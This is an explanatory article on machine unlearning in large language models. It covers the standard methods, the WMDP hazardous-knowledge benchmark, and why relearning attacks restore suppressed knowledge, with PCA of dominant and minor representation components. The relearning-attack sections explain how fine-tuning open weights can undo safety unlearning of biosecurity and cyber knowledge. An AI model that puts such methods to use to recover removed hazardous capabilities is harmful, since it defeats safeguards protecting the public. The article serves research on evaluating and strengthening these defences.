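# Why unlearned language models relearn: dominant and minor components of representations

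## What machine unlearning does and how the standard methods work

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on chosen data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, because the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to erasure and models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training text. For large language models, unlearning is also meant to remove copyrighted material and knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Current methods can make a model fail questions on a chosen subject, but a short round of further training often restores the right answers. Researchers have offered several explanations for this.

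A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its output depends on the text and on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds text through the model, computes a loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset, and the unlearning methods below are fine-tuning with an unusual loss.

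A language model passes input text through a stack of layers to produce output probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly published model with about eight billion weights that is used in much of the research covered here, has 32 layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This vector is called a representation, or often a "hidden" representation because it never appears in the output. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The MLPs matter most for unlearning because earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge in them.

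### The unlearning problem

The goal of machine unlearning is to change a model's original weights $\theta_0$ into new weights $\theta_u$ so that the model loses the knowledge in a forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ but keeps its performance on a retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats a model trained on the retain set alone as the ideal result.

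In principle, a developer can produce a model that never saw the forget set by deleting that set from the training data and training again from scratch. But pretraining is by far the most expensive part of making a language model, so repeating it for every erasure request or newly noticed hazard is impractical. Older methods with mathematical guarantees don't help much, because they need the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is intractable for models this large.

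A further difficulty with hazardous knowledge is that nobody has a complete list of the documents a model learned it from. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets the harder task of unlearning a whole field of knowledge from a limited sample of texts. The retain set is also a sample in practice. Instead of all the rest of the training data, as in the textbook definition, it is a modest collection of ordinary text that represents everything the model should still be able to do.

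How long the removal has to last depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves its model over the internet can filter requests, restrict fine-tuning, and unlearn again after a customer has fine-tuned. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind, and suggested that a provider could serve the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved researchers. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses these controls. Anyone can download and fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so any protection has to come from the weights themselves. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which traces the fragility of unlearning to the directions in which representations vary most, identifies models with published weights as the case where that fragility does the most harm.

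### Losses on outputs

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Take a harmless forget set with one entry, the question $x$ "What is the capital of France?" and the answer $y$ "Paris". Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. Ordinary training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent flips the sign and lowers

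$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the forget set. The hope is that if descending this slope taught the model the fact, climbing it will undo the lesson.

The loss used in gradient ascent has no lower bound. It is about −0.1 when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, −4.6 at 0.01, and −9.2 at 0.0001, so the optimizer keeps reducing the probability long after the answer has become very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the gradient stays roughly constant in size for an example the model already gets wrong, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the last. This leads to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general ability drops towards zero and its output turns to gibberish. When they used gradient ascent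 to unlearn 1% of the data in TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors, the model's resemblance to one retrained without that data peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a technique for training models on human preferences. That technique uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget-set answer as rejected and supplies no preferred answer at all, which leaves

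$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, kept frozen for comparison, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss depends on how likely the answer is *relative to* its original likelihood, and it can never go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, example by example, by a weight

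$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models agree and $W$ is 1, so the first step of NPO is a step of gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, once "Paris" has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, $W$ is about 0.02 and that example has little effect on the update. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight at the same point is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a logistic-regression model whose forget examples barely overlap, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The theorem covers only this simple case, but their TOFU experiments agree with it. When the task was to forget 10% of the data, NPO with a retain loss was the only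 method they tried that kept both a meaningful resemblance to the retrained model and most of the general ability.

### Losses on representations

The losses in gradient ascent and NPO depend only on the model's output probabilities and do not specify which internal changes should lower them. Another family of losses is computed directly from the model's internal representations.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, picks a layer and drives the representation of every forget-set token towards one fixed, meaningless point:

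$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\sum_{t\in x}\big\|\mathbf{h}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{h}(t)$ is the current representation of token $t$, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length one drawn before unlearning begins, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, used a computed direction from "expert" to "novice" instead of a random one. If the loss gets near its minimum, the later layers receive almost the same vector whatever the forget-set text was about, so they have little to base an answer on. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this makes the model's next-token scores random and unconfident, which would account for its wrong or nonsensical replies. They also found that the loss fails to converge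 if the representations are longer than $c$ to begin with. This tends to happen deeper in the network, so RMU works less well in middle and late layers.

MLP Breaking sets no target point. It asks only that the new output of an MLP have nothing in common with the old one. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, introduced it. The loss adds up one term for every token in a text and averages the totals over the forget set. In the notation of Xiao and colleagues, the term for token $t$ is

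$$\ell_{\text{MLP}}(t) = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\langle\mathbf{h}(t),\mathbf{h}_o(t)\rangle}{\|\mathbf{h}_o(t)\|^2}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}(t)$ is the MLP's output for the token, $\mathbf{h}_o(t)$ is the original model's MLP output at the same place, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is zero when two vectors are perpendicular. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each term therefore starts at 1, when the new and old outputs are the same, falls to its minimum of 0 when they are perpendicular, and stays there if the new output turns further away. Sondej and Yang's formula divides by an average squared length instead of each token's own, so that later layers, whose outputs are longer, do not dominate the sum.

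The dot product has an advantage over the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which an earlier method, Circuit Breakers, used. A cosine can be made small without removing any of the old output. Suppose the old output is (3, 4). Adding the large perpendicular vector (40, −30) gives (43, −26), whose cosine with the original is only about 0.1, even though the sum still contains all of the old output. The MLP Breaking term for the same vector is still exactly 1. In Sondej and Yang's experiments, using the cosine tended to make the activations grow and damaged the model more for the same amount of forgetting. They also report that acting on MLP outputs, before these merge into the residual stream, improved the trade-off between forgetting and damage by 40%.

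### The retain loss

All four losses describe only what should go wrong. Since a badly broken model satisfies each of them, researchers add a second term computed on the retain set and minimize the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance. For gradient ascent and NPO the retain term is usually the ordinary training loss on retain-set text. For RMU and MLP Breaking it measures how far the representations of retain-set tokens have moved from where the original model had them.

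Zhang and colleagues found that raising the retain term's weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, but raising it further weakened forgetting. They guess that the retain term preserves grammar and answer format, leaving the forget term to act on the particular facts. Sondej and Yang are more sceptical of retain training as a repair. In their experience, breaking a model is easy but repairing it is slow and expensive, so they think a method should avoid the damage in the first place.

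Choosing the retain set also takes judgement. Li and colleagues used general encyclopedia text, because training on a retain set too similar to the forget set restored some of the knowledge they were removing. As a result, the model also lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and its scores on introductory virology and computer security fell heavily. Xiao and colleagues instead matched the retain set to the subject, using biology pages for the biology task and computing pages for the security task.

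### Measuring forgetting and damage

Most of the evidence on relearning comes from three sets of questions. Two of them, WMDP-Bio on biosecurity and WMDP-Cyber on computer security, are part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark with 3,668 multiple-choice questions in its published version. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The benchmark is called a proxy because its makers removed the most sensitive material and asked instead about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but that a high score does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

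Many WMDP questions draw on the same pieces of information, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has forgotten a particular fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore filtered the benchmark to reduce the overlap. Sondej and Yang filtered it further, to 144 biology and 203 cyber questions, and Xiao and colleagues use their selection. The full biology test has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Each question in this selection comes with three short declarative sentences that state its content. These sentences make up the forget set and the questions serve as the test, so a model cannot pass as having forgotten a fact just by losing one wording of it.

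The third set, Years, also comes from Deeb and Roger and contains harmless facts about when twentieth-century events happened. A typical question would be when the World Health Organization was founded, with 1948 among the options. Dates suit the purpose well because knowing one hardly helps anyone guess another.

Xiao and colleagues, following Sondej and Yang, compute accuracy as the average probability that the model assigns to the right option. If the right option is 1948 and the model assigns it 40%, the model scores 0.4 on that question, whether or not 1948 was the most probable option. The score therefore reflects partial knowledge that a count of correct answers would miss.

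Two further measures track damage. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice examination in school and university subjects. WikiText loss is the ordinary next-token loss on Wikipedia text, given here as a multiple of the original model's value, so that 1.000 means no change and 1.500 means a loss half as large again. The results of Xiao and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B on the cyber questions, with a retain loss in every case, look like this:

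| Model | WMDP-Cyber accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | WikiText loss (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 65.1 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 61.3 | 1.503 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 60.6 | 1.578 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 52.8 | 1.207 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 61.8 | 1.132 |

All four methods bring accuracy down to about the level of guessing. Which method does more damage depends on the measure. RMU lowers MMLU by twelve points with a moderate rise in WikiText loss, whereas gradient ascent lowers MMLU by only four points but raises WikiText loss by half. The last column is not a fair basis for ranking the methods, because the experimenters stopped each one at its own WikiText threshold, chosen to bring accuracy near chance while keeping MMLU reasonable. Not every run brought accuracy near chance. On Years, gradient ascent lowered it only from 68.4% to 46.1%.

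Sondej and Yang report that even their best output-based loss stopped a model from producing an answer but not from recognizing it in a list of options, while losses on representations prevented both. The table shows that gradient ascent and NPO, which are also output-based, can prevent recognition on the cyber questions, but with a large increase in WikiText loss. Sondej and Yang allowed much less damage in their main experiments, ending their own method's runs once WikiText loss had risen by 0.1%, and this may fully explain the disagreement.

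A model without the knowledge would score near 25%, and so would a model whose weights still hold the knowledge but whose later layers no longer turn it into an answer.

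## Relearning attacks as a test of whether knowledge was removed

If a model's accuracy falls to guessing level after unlearning, the knowledge may have been removed from its weights, or only suppressed, so that the weights still contain it but the model does not show it in its answers. Someone with access to the weights may be able to undo suppression by fine-tuning, but would have to supply removed knowledge from elsewhere.

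Deeb and Roger define removal by means of a counterfactual. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949, that every training text gave the later year, and that a developer trained the model and unlearned the date in exactly the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the finished weights which of the two histories they came from. The weights may still differ, since training involves chance, but not in a way that depends on the year. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, removal requires

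$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the founding date is equally likely to be 1948 or 1949, weights that determine the date share one bit of information with it, and removing the knowledge reduces that to zero. The definition covers only questions that general knowledge cannot answer. For example, anyone who knows what the organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, even after unlearning the actual date.

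By this standard, a very low score can be evidence against removal. If a model reliably assigns the right year a probability below chance, an attacker can find the answer by looking for the option with unusually low probability. Gradient ascent tends to produce this pattern because it keeps lowering the probability of the right answer.

Measuring the mutual information directly would take many pretraining runs with different dates in the text, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, either from the model's representations or from what it can do after further training.

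### Low scores with intact representations

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, examined the representations of models whose scores had collapsed. In one series of experiments they put Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, through 100 unlearning requests in succession and then fine-tuned it briefly. The outcome for gradient ascent depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step:

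| Learning rate | Tested on | Original accuracy (%) | After unlearning (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | Forget set | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| 0.000005 | Retain set | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | Forget set | 78.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.00003 | Retain set | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Models unlearned with gentle settings and with a high learning rate both look ruined afterwards, but their representations differ. Xu and colleagues tracked the direction along which each layer's representations vary most. They also computed centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two sets of representations are in their overall arrangement. With gentle settings, the direction hardly turned and the alignment stayed near 1. With the high learning rate, the direction turned sharply, the alignment dropped sharply, and relearning restored neither.

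They explain the result at the lower learning rate by where the weights changed. Output probabilities are very sensitive to some weights, especially those near the last layer. A small change to these weights can ruin every score while barely changing the features that earlier layers compute. Neither learning rate produced successful unlearning, since the model unlearned at the lower rate recovers everything and the one unlearned at the higher rate has also lost what it knew from the retain set.

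Both measures summarize the arrangement of a whole set of representations, so the model could lose a single fact, such as a date, without changing either one. They show that most of what the model uses to process the forgotten text is still there, but not that any particular fact is.

### Why the attacker's data must leave out the tested facts

A more direct check is to fine-tune the model and see whether it recovers the facts. If the fine-tuning data contain the tested facts, though, the result doesn't show whether unlearning had removed them, because a model that had never seen them would learn them too. In several runs by Xu and colleagues, relearning on the forget set raised accuracy on that set above the original model's. They suggest that unlearning can act as a kind of data augmentation, but ordinary training on the tested texts would also produce the gain.

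*BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, still attacks its models with one pass over the whole forget set, and finds that the method performs worse. That result alone doesn't show whether the attack brought back knowledge the model still had or taught it again.

One remedy is to compare how fast the unlearned model and a model that never saw the facts learn them. If the unlearned model is faster, some trace of the facts presumably remained. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, where retraining without the forget set takes little compute. Models unlearned with the paper's own method relearned more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but still faster than the retrained model. *UNO* (2025) uses a retrained control for image generators. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models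 produced less of the forgotten class after the attack than the control did, but on celebrity faces, one type of generator recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than the control.

When the knowledge comes from pretraining, researchers normally have no control model that never learned it, because producing one means repeating the pretraining without that knowledge. Deeb and Roger also point out that some unlearning methods are designed to slow fine-tuning. A model treated this way could relearn slowly even if its weights still held all the knowledge.

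The other remedy is to test the model on facts the attacker was not given. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) includes a version of this test, which gives the attacker part of the forget set and measures recovery beyond that part. Deeb and Roger had already developed the idea into a complete protocol.

### Retraining on T

Five events can illustrate their protocol, retraining on T (RTT): the founding of the World Health Organization (1948), the sinking of the Titanic (1912), the first Moon landing (1969), the release of Pac-Man (1980) and the accession of Juan Carlos I of Spain (1975).

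1. The experimenters split the facts at random into two parts, T and V. Suppose that the accession falls into V and the other four events into T. The facts must share as little information as possible, so that knowing the dates in T does not help anyone guess the date in V.
2. They unlearn all five facts. The model's probability for 1975, out of the options 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, drops from perhaps 70% to 25%.
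3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the four facts in T. It soon answers those correctly, which is of no interest, because the attacker supplied the answers.
4. They test the model on V. The fine-tuning data never mentioned the accession.

Suppose the probability of 1975 now climbs back to 65%. The dates of a shipwreck and an arcade game are not evidence for 1975 over 1973, so the information favoring 1975 must have been in the weights all along.

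The attack can work because unlearning treated T and V alike. If it interfered with something that the model uses for all the dates, then training on four of them may repair that shared part and bring back the fifth. Deeb and Roger write the developer's task as a search for the unlearning procedure that does best against the best attack:

$$U^*=\operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

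As the subscripts indicate, the developer unlearns on both T and V, while the attacker sees only T. RTT uses a single attack, fine-tuning, instead of taking the maximum over all attacks.

### The first results

Deeb and Roger published the test in October 2024, with experiments mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used the Years questions, their deduplicated version of WMDP, and MMLU regrouped into ten broad categories with little in common. A fourth set, Random Birthdays, paired invented names with random years of birth. No model could already know these pairings, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on them.

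The experimenters tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and random incorrect answer, which fine-tunes the model on sentences that state the wrong options. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5%. Each attack trained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on a set V of 157 others. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. The experimenters tried six learning rates for up to six passes over the data, kept the best result, and averaged over two choices of V.

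They summarize the outcome as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}.$$

The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on all three sets of pretraining knowledge. A model that only guesses would still have a recovery rate of 36% if the original model scored 70%, but rates above 88% mean that fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

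Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years questions until retain accuracy fell to 25%, and relearning still recovered accuracy on the forgotten dates. Removing the retain loss often made no difference, so the need to protect other abilities does not explain the failure. They also attacked an RMU model that Li and colleagues had published and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

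In one experiment, they taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning didn't change the layers that had learned the birthdays, so the information was still present. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to suppress particular people's dates rather than birthdays in general. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. RTT then raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, so the attack can uncover suppressed knowledge even when the suppression is selective.

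### Knowledge that fine-tuning put there

After ordinary unlearning of Random Birthdays, the recovery rate stayed below 35% for gradient ascent with a retain loss and for random incorrect answers, but was still high for RMU. The first two methods had failed on everything the model learned in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which unlearning can reverse. If so, a benchmark that first inserts its facts by fine-tuning will make unlearning look more robust than it is. TOFU inserts its facts this way, as any benchmark of invented facts must. But the evidence comes from a single dataset, Random Birthdays, and a small error in that dataset changed the result. An early version accidentally contained a few repeated names with different dates, and RTT did recover the information on that version. RTT failed to recover it only after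 a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to replace the duplicates.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, avoid TOFU for this reason and unlearn only what the base model already contains.

### How later studies use the test

The two 2026 studies that try to place unlearning in low-variance directions both use this protocol, with different settings. Xiao and colleagues put 80% of the facts into T and 20% into V. They fine-tune for 100 passes over T on the WMDP questions and 30 on Years, average the accuracy over neighbouring passes to reduce noise, and report the highest average. Sondej and colleagues split the WMDP questions in half, fine-tune for ten passes, and report the worst result for the defender.

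The standard unlearning methods still fail under relearning attacks. After Xiao and colleagues unlearned a model with gradient ascent, its accuracy on the cyber questions was at chance level, but RTT raised it to 57.0%, close to the original 57.6%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a related pattern on three models, where the methods that looked best before a relearning attack allowed the most knowledge to be recovered after it.

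Studies also differ in which number they emphasize. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), another study that uses RTT, measures recovery as accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it, which is the relearning gap. Xiao and colleagues report the gap alongside relearn accuracy, but warn that it is hard to compare between methods with different starting points. Their own results on Years illustrate the problem:

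| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Relearn accuracy (%) | Relearning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 | 64.0 | 18.0 |
| NPO | 27.9 | 63.4 | 35.6 |

After the attack, the two models have about the same accuracy. The gap for gradient ascent is half as large only because it suppressed less knowledge before the attack. Relearn accuracy therefore better measures how much knowledge an attacker ends up with.

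### What recovery proves

If T reveals nothing about V, recovery on V shows that information remained in the weights, and it also gives a minimum amount. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that for a question with four equally likely options and an attacker who is wrong with probability $e$,

$$I \;\geq\; 2-H(e)-e\log_2 3,\qquad H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

A relearn accuracy of 62% means $e=0.38$, so the weights must hold an average of at least 0.44 of the 2 bits in each answer. At 25% accuracy, the minimum is zero.

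This argument depends on how a model that never learned the facts would score after the same attack. Deeb and Roger tested this on Random Birthdays, and the best score they could get was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from random guessing. Choosing the best score from many learning rates and passes would by itself push the result somewhat above chance. On this dataset, a relearn accuracy of about 30% is therefore no evidence that any knowledge survived unlearning.

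Benchmarks with fictional content make it easy to run the control on a model that never saw the content, but such a model sometimes improves too. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU and so could not have known the answers, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on other questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations within the benchmark. Each fictional author has ten questions, so some direct overlap between the training and test questions may also have contributed. In either case, part of any "recovery" on such questions is new learning.

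No one can run this control easily on Years or WMDP, because any capable model has read about the twentieth century and about biology. Researchers therefore have to judge whether the facts in these datasets are independent. Deeb and Roger cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cyber questions to 785 by removing near-duplicates and questions built on a common template, and checked the closest remaining pairs by hand. Even a date can sometimes be inferred from related facts outside the forget set. For example, Juan Carlos became king two days after Franco died in November 1975. A model that had lost the date of the accession but kept the date of Franco's death could still work out the year once fine-tuning had repaired its ability to answer. Its weights would then fail the mutual-information criterion because of a fact that nobody had tried to unlearn.

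Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on T does more than recover removed knowledge. After gradient ascent on the biology questions, RTT raised accuracy from 29.0% to 69.0%, five points above the original model's 64.0%. Practice with the question format could explain this, as could knowledge that T shares with V, or a lucky choice of checkpoint. The main results don't include scores after the same attack for the original model or for a model without the knowledge, so the size of the effect is unknown. An effect of five points cannot account for a rise of forty, but it matters much more when two methods differ by only a few points.

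A relearning attack can also appear to recover knowledge because it repairs a damaged model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes a Zephyr-7B-β model that gradient ascent had damaged so badly that its general accuracy was 26.3%. The relearning attack raised its score on the forgotten subject by 16.5 points and its general accuracy to 54.5%. A competent model can often beat the 25% expected from guessing on a multiple-choice question by eliminating poor options, even if it doesn't know the fact in question. Some of the 16.5-point gain may therefore reflect restored competence.

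### What a failed attack proves

When V does not come back, we know only that one attack with one budget failed. The developer's formula takes a maximum over all attacks, and RTT gives a lower bound on that maximum. A better learning rate, more training or an attacker who adapts to the unlearning method might recover more.

Deeb and Roger describe a case that RTT would probably miss. If an unlearning method suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T would restore the facts in T but not those in V, even though the weights still held every fact. They say that RTT is stricter than earlier tests, but that passing it does not guarantee the facts were removed.

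A relearning attack that tries too few fine-tuning settings can make a weak defence look sound. Deeb and Roger also attacked a model protected by RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to harmful representations to leave less information for fine-tuning to use. They tried more learning rates and training lengths than in their other experiments, and reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned an unprotected model.

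The format of the attacker's data also affects how many examples relearning takes. Feng and colleagues unlearned biology from one model with multiple-choice questions and from another with running text, then fine-tuned both models on retain data in each format. Recovery generally took fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An attacker who doesn't know which format the developer used may therefore underestimate how much knowledge remains.

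A model can also resist relearning because it no longer works. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three most destructive unlearning runs in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* recovered at most 1.2 points because the models stayed collapsed. Xu and colleagues' high-learning-rate model also collapsed, scoring 2.1% on the forget set after relearning and 1.8% on the retain set. They reserve "irreversible forgetting" for lasting loss that is confined to the forget set, so low accuracy after relearning is weak evidence that knowledge was removed unless the model has kept its general ability.

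Small test sets make the results less precise. Deeb and Roger estimate an uncertainty of up to 5.5 points from two runs with 157 questions each. Xiao and colleagues use smaller WMDP sets, and a split containing a fifth of the questions has about 41 for cyber and 29 for biology. If each answer were scored as right or wrong, the corresponding uncertainty for one split could reach 15 points for cyber and 18 for biology. Xiao and colleagues average probabilities instead, which should reduce the uncertainty by an amount that depends on how confident the model's answers are.

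## Dominant and minor components, and what unlearning and relearning do to them

Training on four dates can bring back a fifth if unlearning damaged something the model uses for all five. To look for this shared part, researchers compare the model's representations before unlearning, after it, and after a relearning attack. In Llama-3.1-8B, each representation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, many of which rise and fall together, so comparing them one at a time reveals little. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes these vectors using a new set of directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along each.

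### Principal component analysis

Suppose a layer computed only two numbers per token, and four tokens had the vectors (16, 18), (4, 2), (14, 7) and (6, 13). The first step, centring, subtracts their average, (10, 10), from each vector, which leaves (6, 8), (−6, −8), (4, −3) and (−4, 3).

The second step looks for the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. A direction is a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length one. The dot product of a centred vector with $\mathbf{v}$ gives its position along that direction, and the variance is the average of the squared positions:

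$$\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle \mathbf{h}_i-\bar{\mathbf{h}},\,\mathbf{v}\rangle^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of vectors and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is their average. Along the horizontal axis the positions are 6, −6, 4 and −4, so the variance is 26. Along the vertical axis the variance is 36.5. Along the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) the positions are 10, −10, 0 and 0, so the variance is 50. No other direction has a larger variance, so this direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first. In two dimensions the only one is (0.8, −0.6), with a variance of 12.5.

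The spectrum of these four vectors is therefore 50 and 12.5, and the first component accounts for 80% of the variance. The total variance of 62.5 is the same as along the original axes, because PCA only changes the directions along which variance is measured.

Vectors of 4,096 numbers have 4,096 components. The dominant ones come first in the spectrum and the minor ones last, but there is no mathematical boundary between the two groups. For their unlearning method, Xiao and colleagues tried several cut-offs and treat the first 31 components as dominant on the cyber and Years questions, but only the first seven on the biology questions. Sondej and colleagues' method damps 512 directions, but their analysis uses the first 50 as the high-variance group, so the 40th component would be dominant there and minor in Xiao and colleagues' study. The two studies also analyse different vectors, MLP outputs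 in Xiao and colleagues' main analysis and MLP inputs in Sondej and colleagues'.

The average vector needs separate treatment because centring removes it from the analysis. It is the same for every token, so it has no variance, but it can still be large. In the example its length is 14.1, while the longest centred vector has length 10. Without centring, the leading direction would be about (0.69, 0.72), almost exactly along the average and about seven degrees from the true first component.

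Xiao and colleagues therefore count the direction of the average as a "0th" component. To test whether it matters, they left it out of Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), their method for keeping the unlearning loss away from dominant directions. On the biology questions, relearn accuracy rose from 26.4% to 35.4%, which is worse than the 29.7% they got without MCU. On the cyber questions, it barely changed (31.7% against 31.6%). They conclude that the average carries widely shared information that relearning restores easily. Only the biology results support this, and the biology test split has about 29 questions.

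### The change ratio and the recovery ratio

To see what happens along each component, Xiao and colleagues follow the same tokens through three versions of a model. The components $\mathbf{v}_k$ come from the original model and stay fixed. A token's position along component $k$ is the dot product of its representation with $\mathbf{v}_k$. Write $o_k$ for that position in the original model, $u_k$ for the position after unlearning and $r_k$ for the position after the relearning attack. The change ratio is the share of unlearning's total movement that falls on component $k$:

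$$\text{change ratio}_k=\frac{|u_k-o_k|}{\sum_j |u_j-o_j|}.$$

The recovery ratio is the fraction of that movement which the attack reverses:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k=\frac{r_k-u_k}{o_k-u_k}.$$

A recovery ratio of 1 means the attack returned the representation to its original position along that component, and 0 means it left unlearning's change in place. The ratio exceeds 1 if relearning overshoots the original position, and is negative if relearning pushes the representation further away from it.

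Here is an invented token in a model with three components:

| Component | Original position | After unlearning | After relearning | Change ratio | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 9.6 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 15% | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5% | 20% |

Unlearning moved the token by 8, 1.5 and 0.5 along the three components, or 10 in all, so the first component accounts for 80% of the movement. The attack then moved the token from 2 to 9.6 along that component, reversing 7.6 of the 8.

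The formula for the change ratio uses absolute distances, but in an appendix Xiao and colleagues describe the ratio as computed from squared distances. Squaring would raise the first component's share in this example from 80% to 96%, so the two versions can make the change look quite differently concentrated.

### Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B

Xiao and colleagues recorded the MLP output in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B at every token of the forget set, which for the cyber questions consists of 609 short sentences. They computed the components and both ratios layer by layer and then averaged over the layers. They make three observations from the resulting curves:

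1. The first few components hold the overwhelming majority of the variance, and the rest form a long tail in which each holds very little.
2. Gradient ascent moves the representations mostly along those leading components. The minor components barely change.
3. The relearning attack reverses much more of the change along dominant components than along minor ones. For the dominant components, the recovery ratio is often above 90%.

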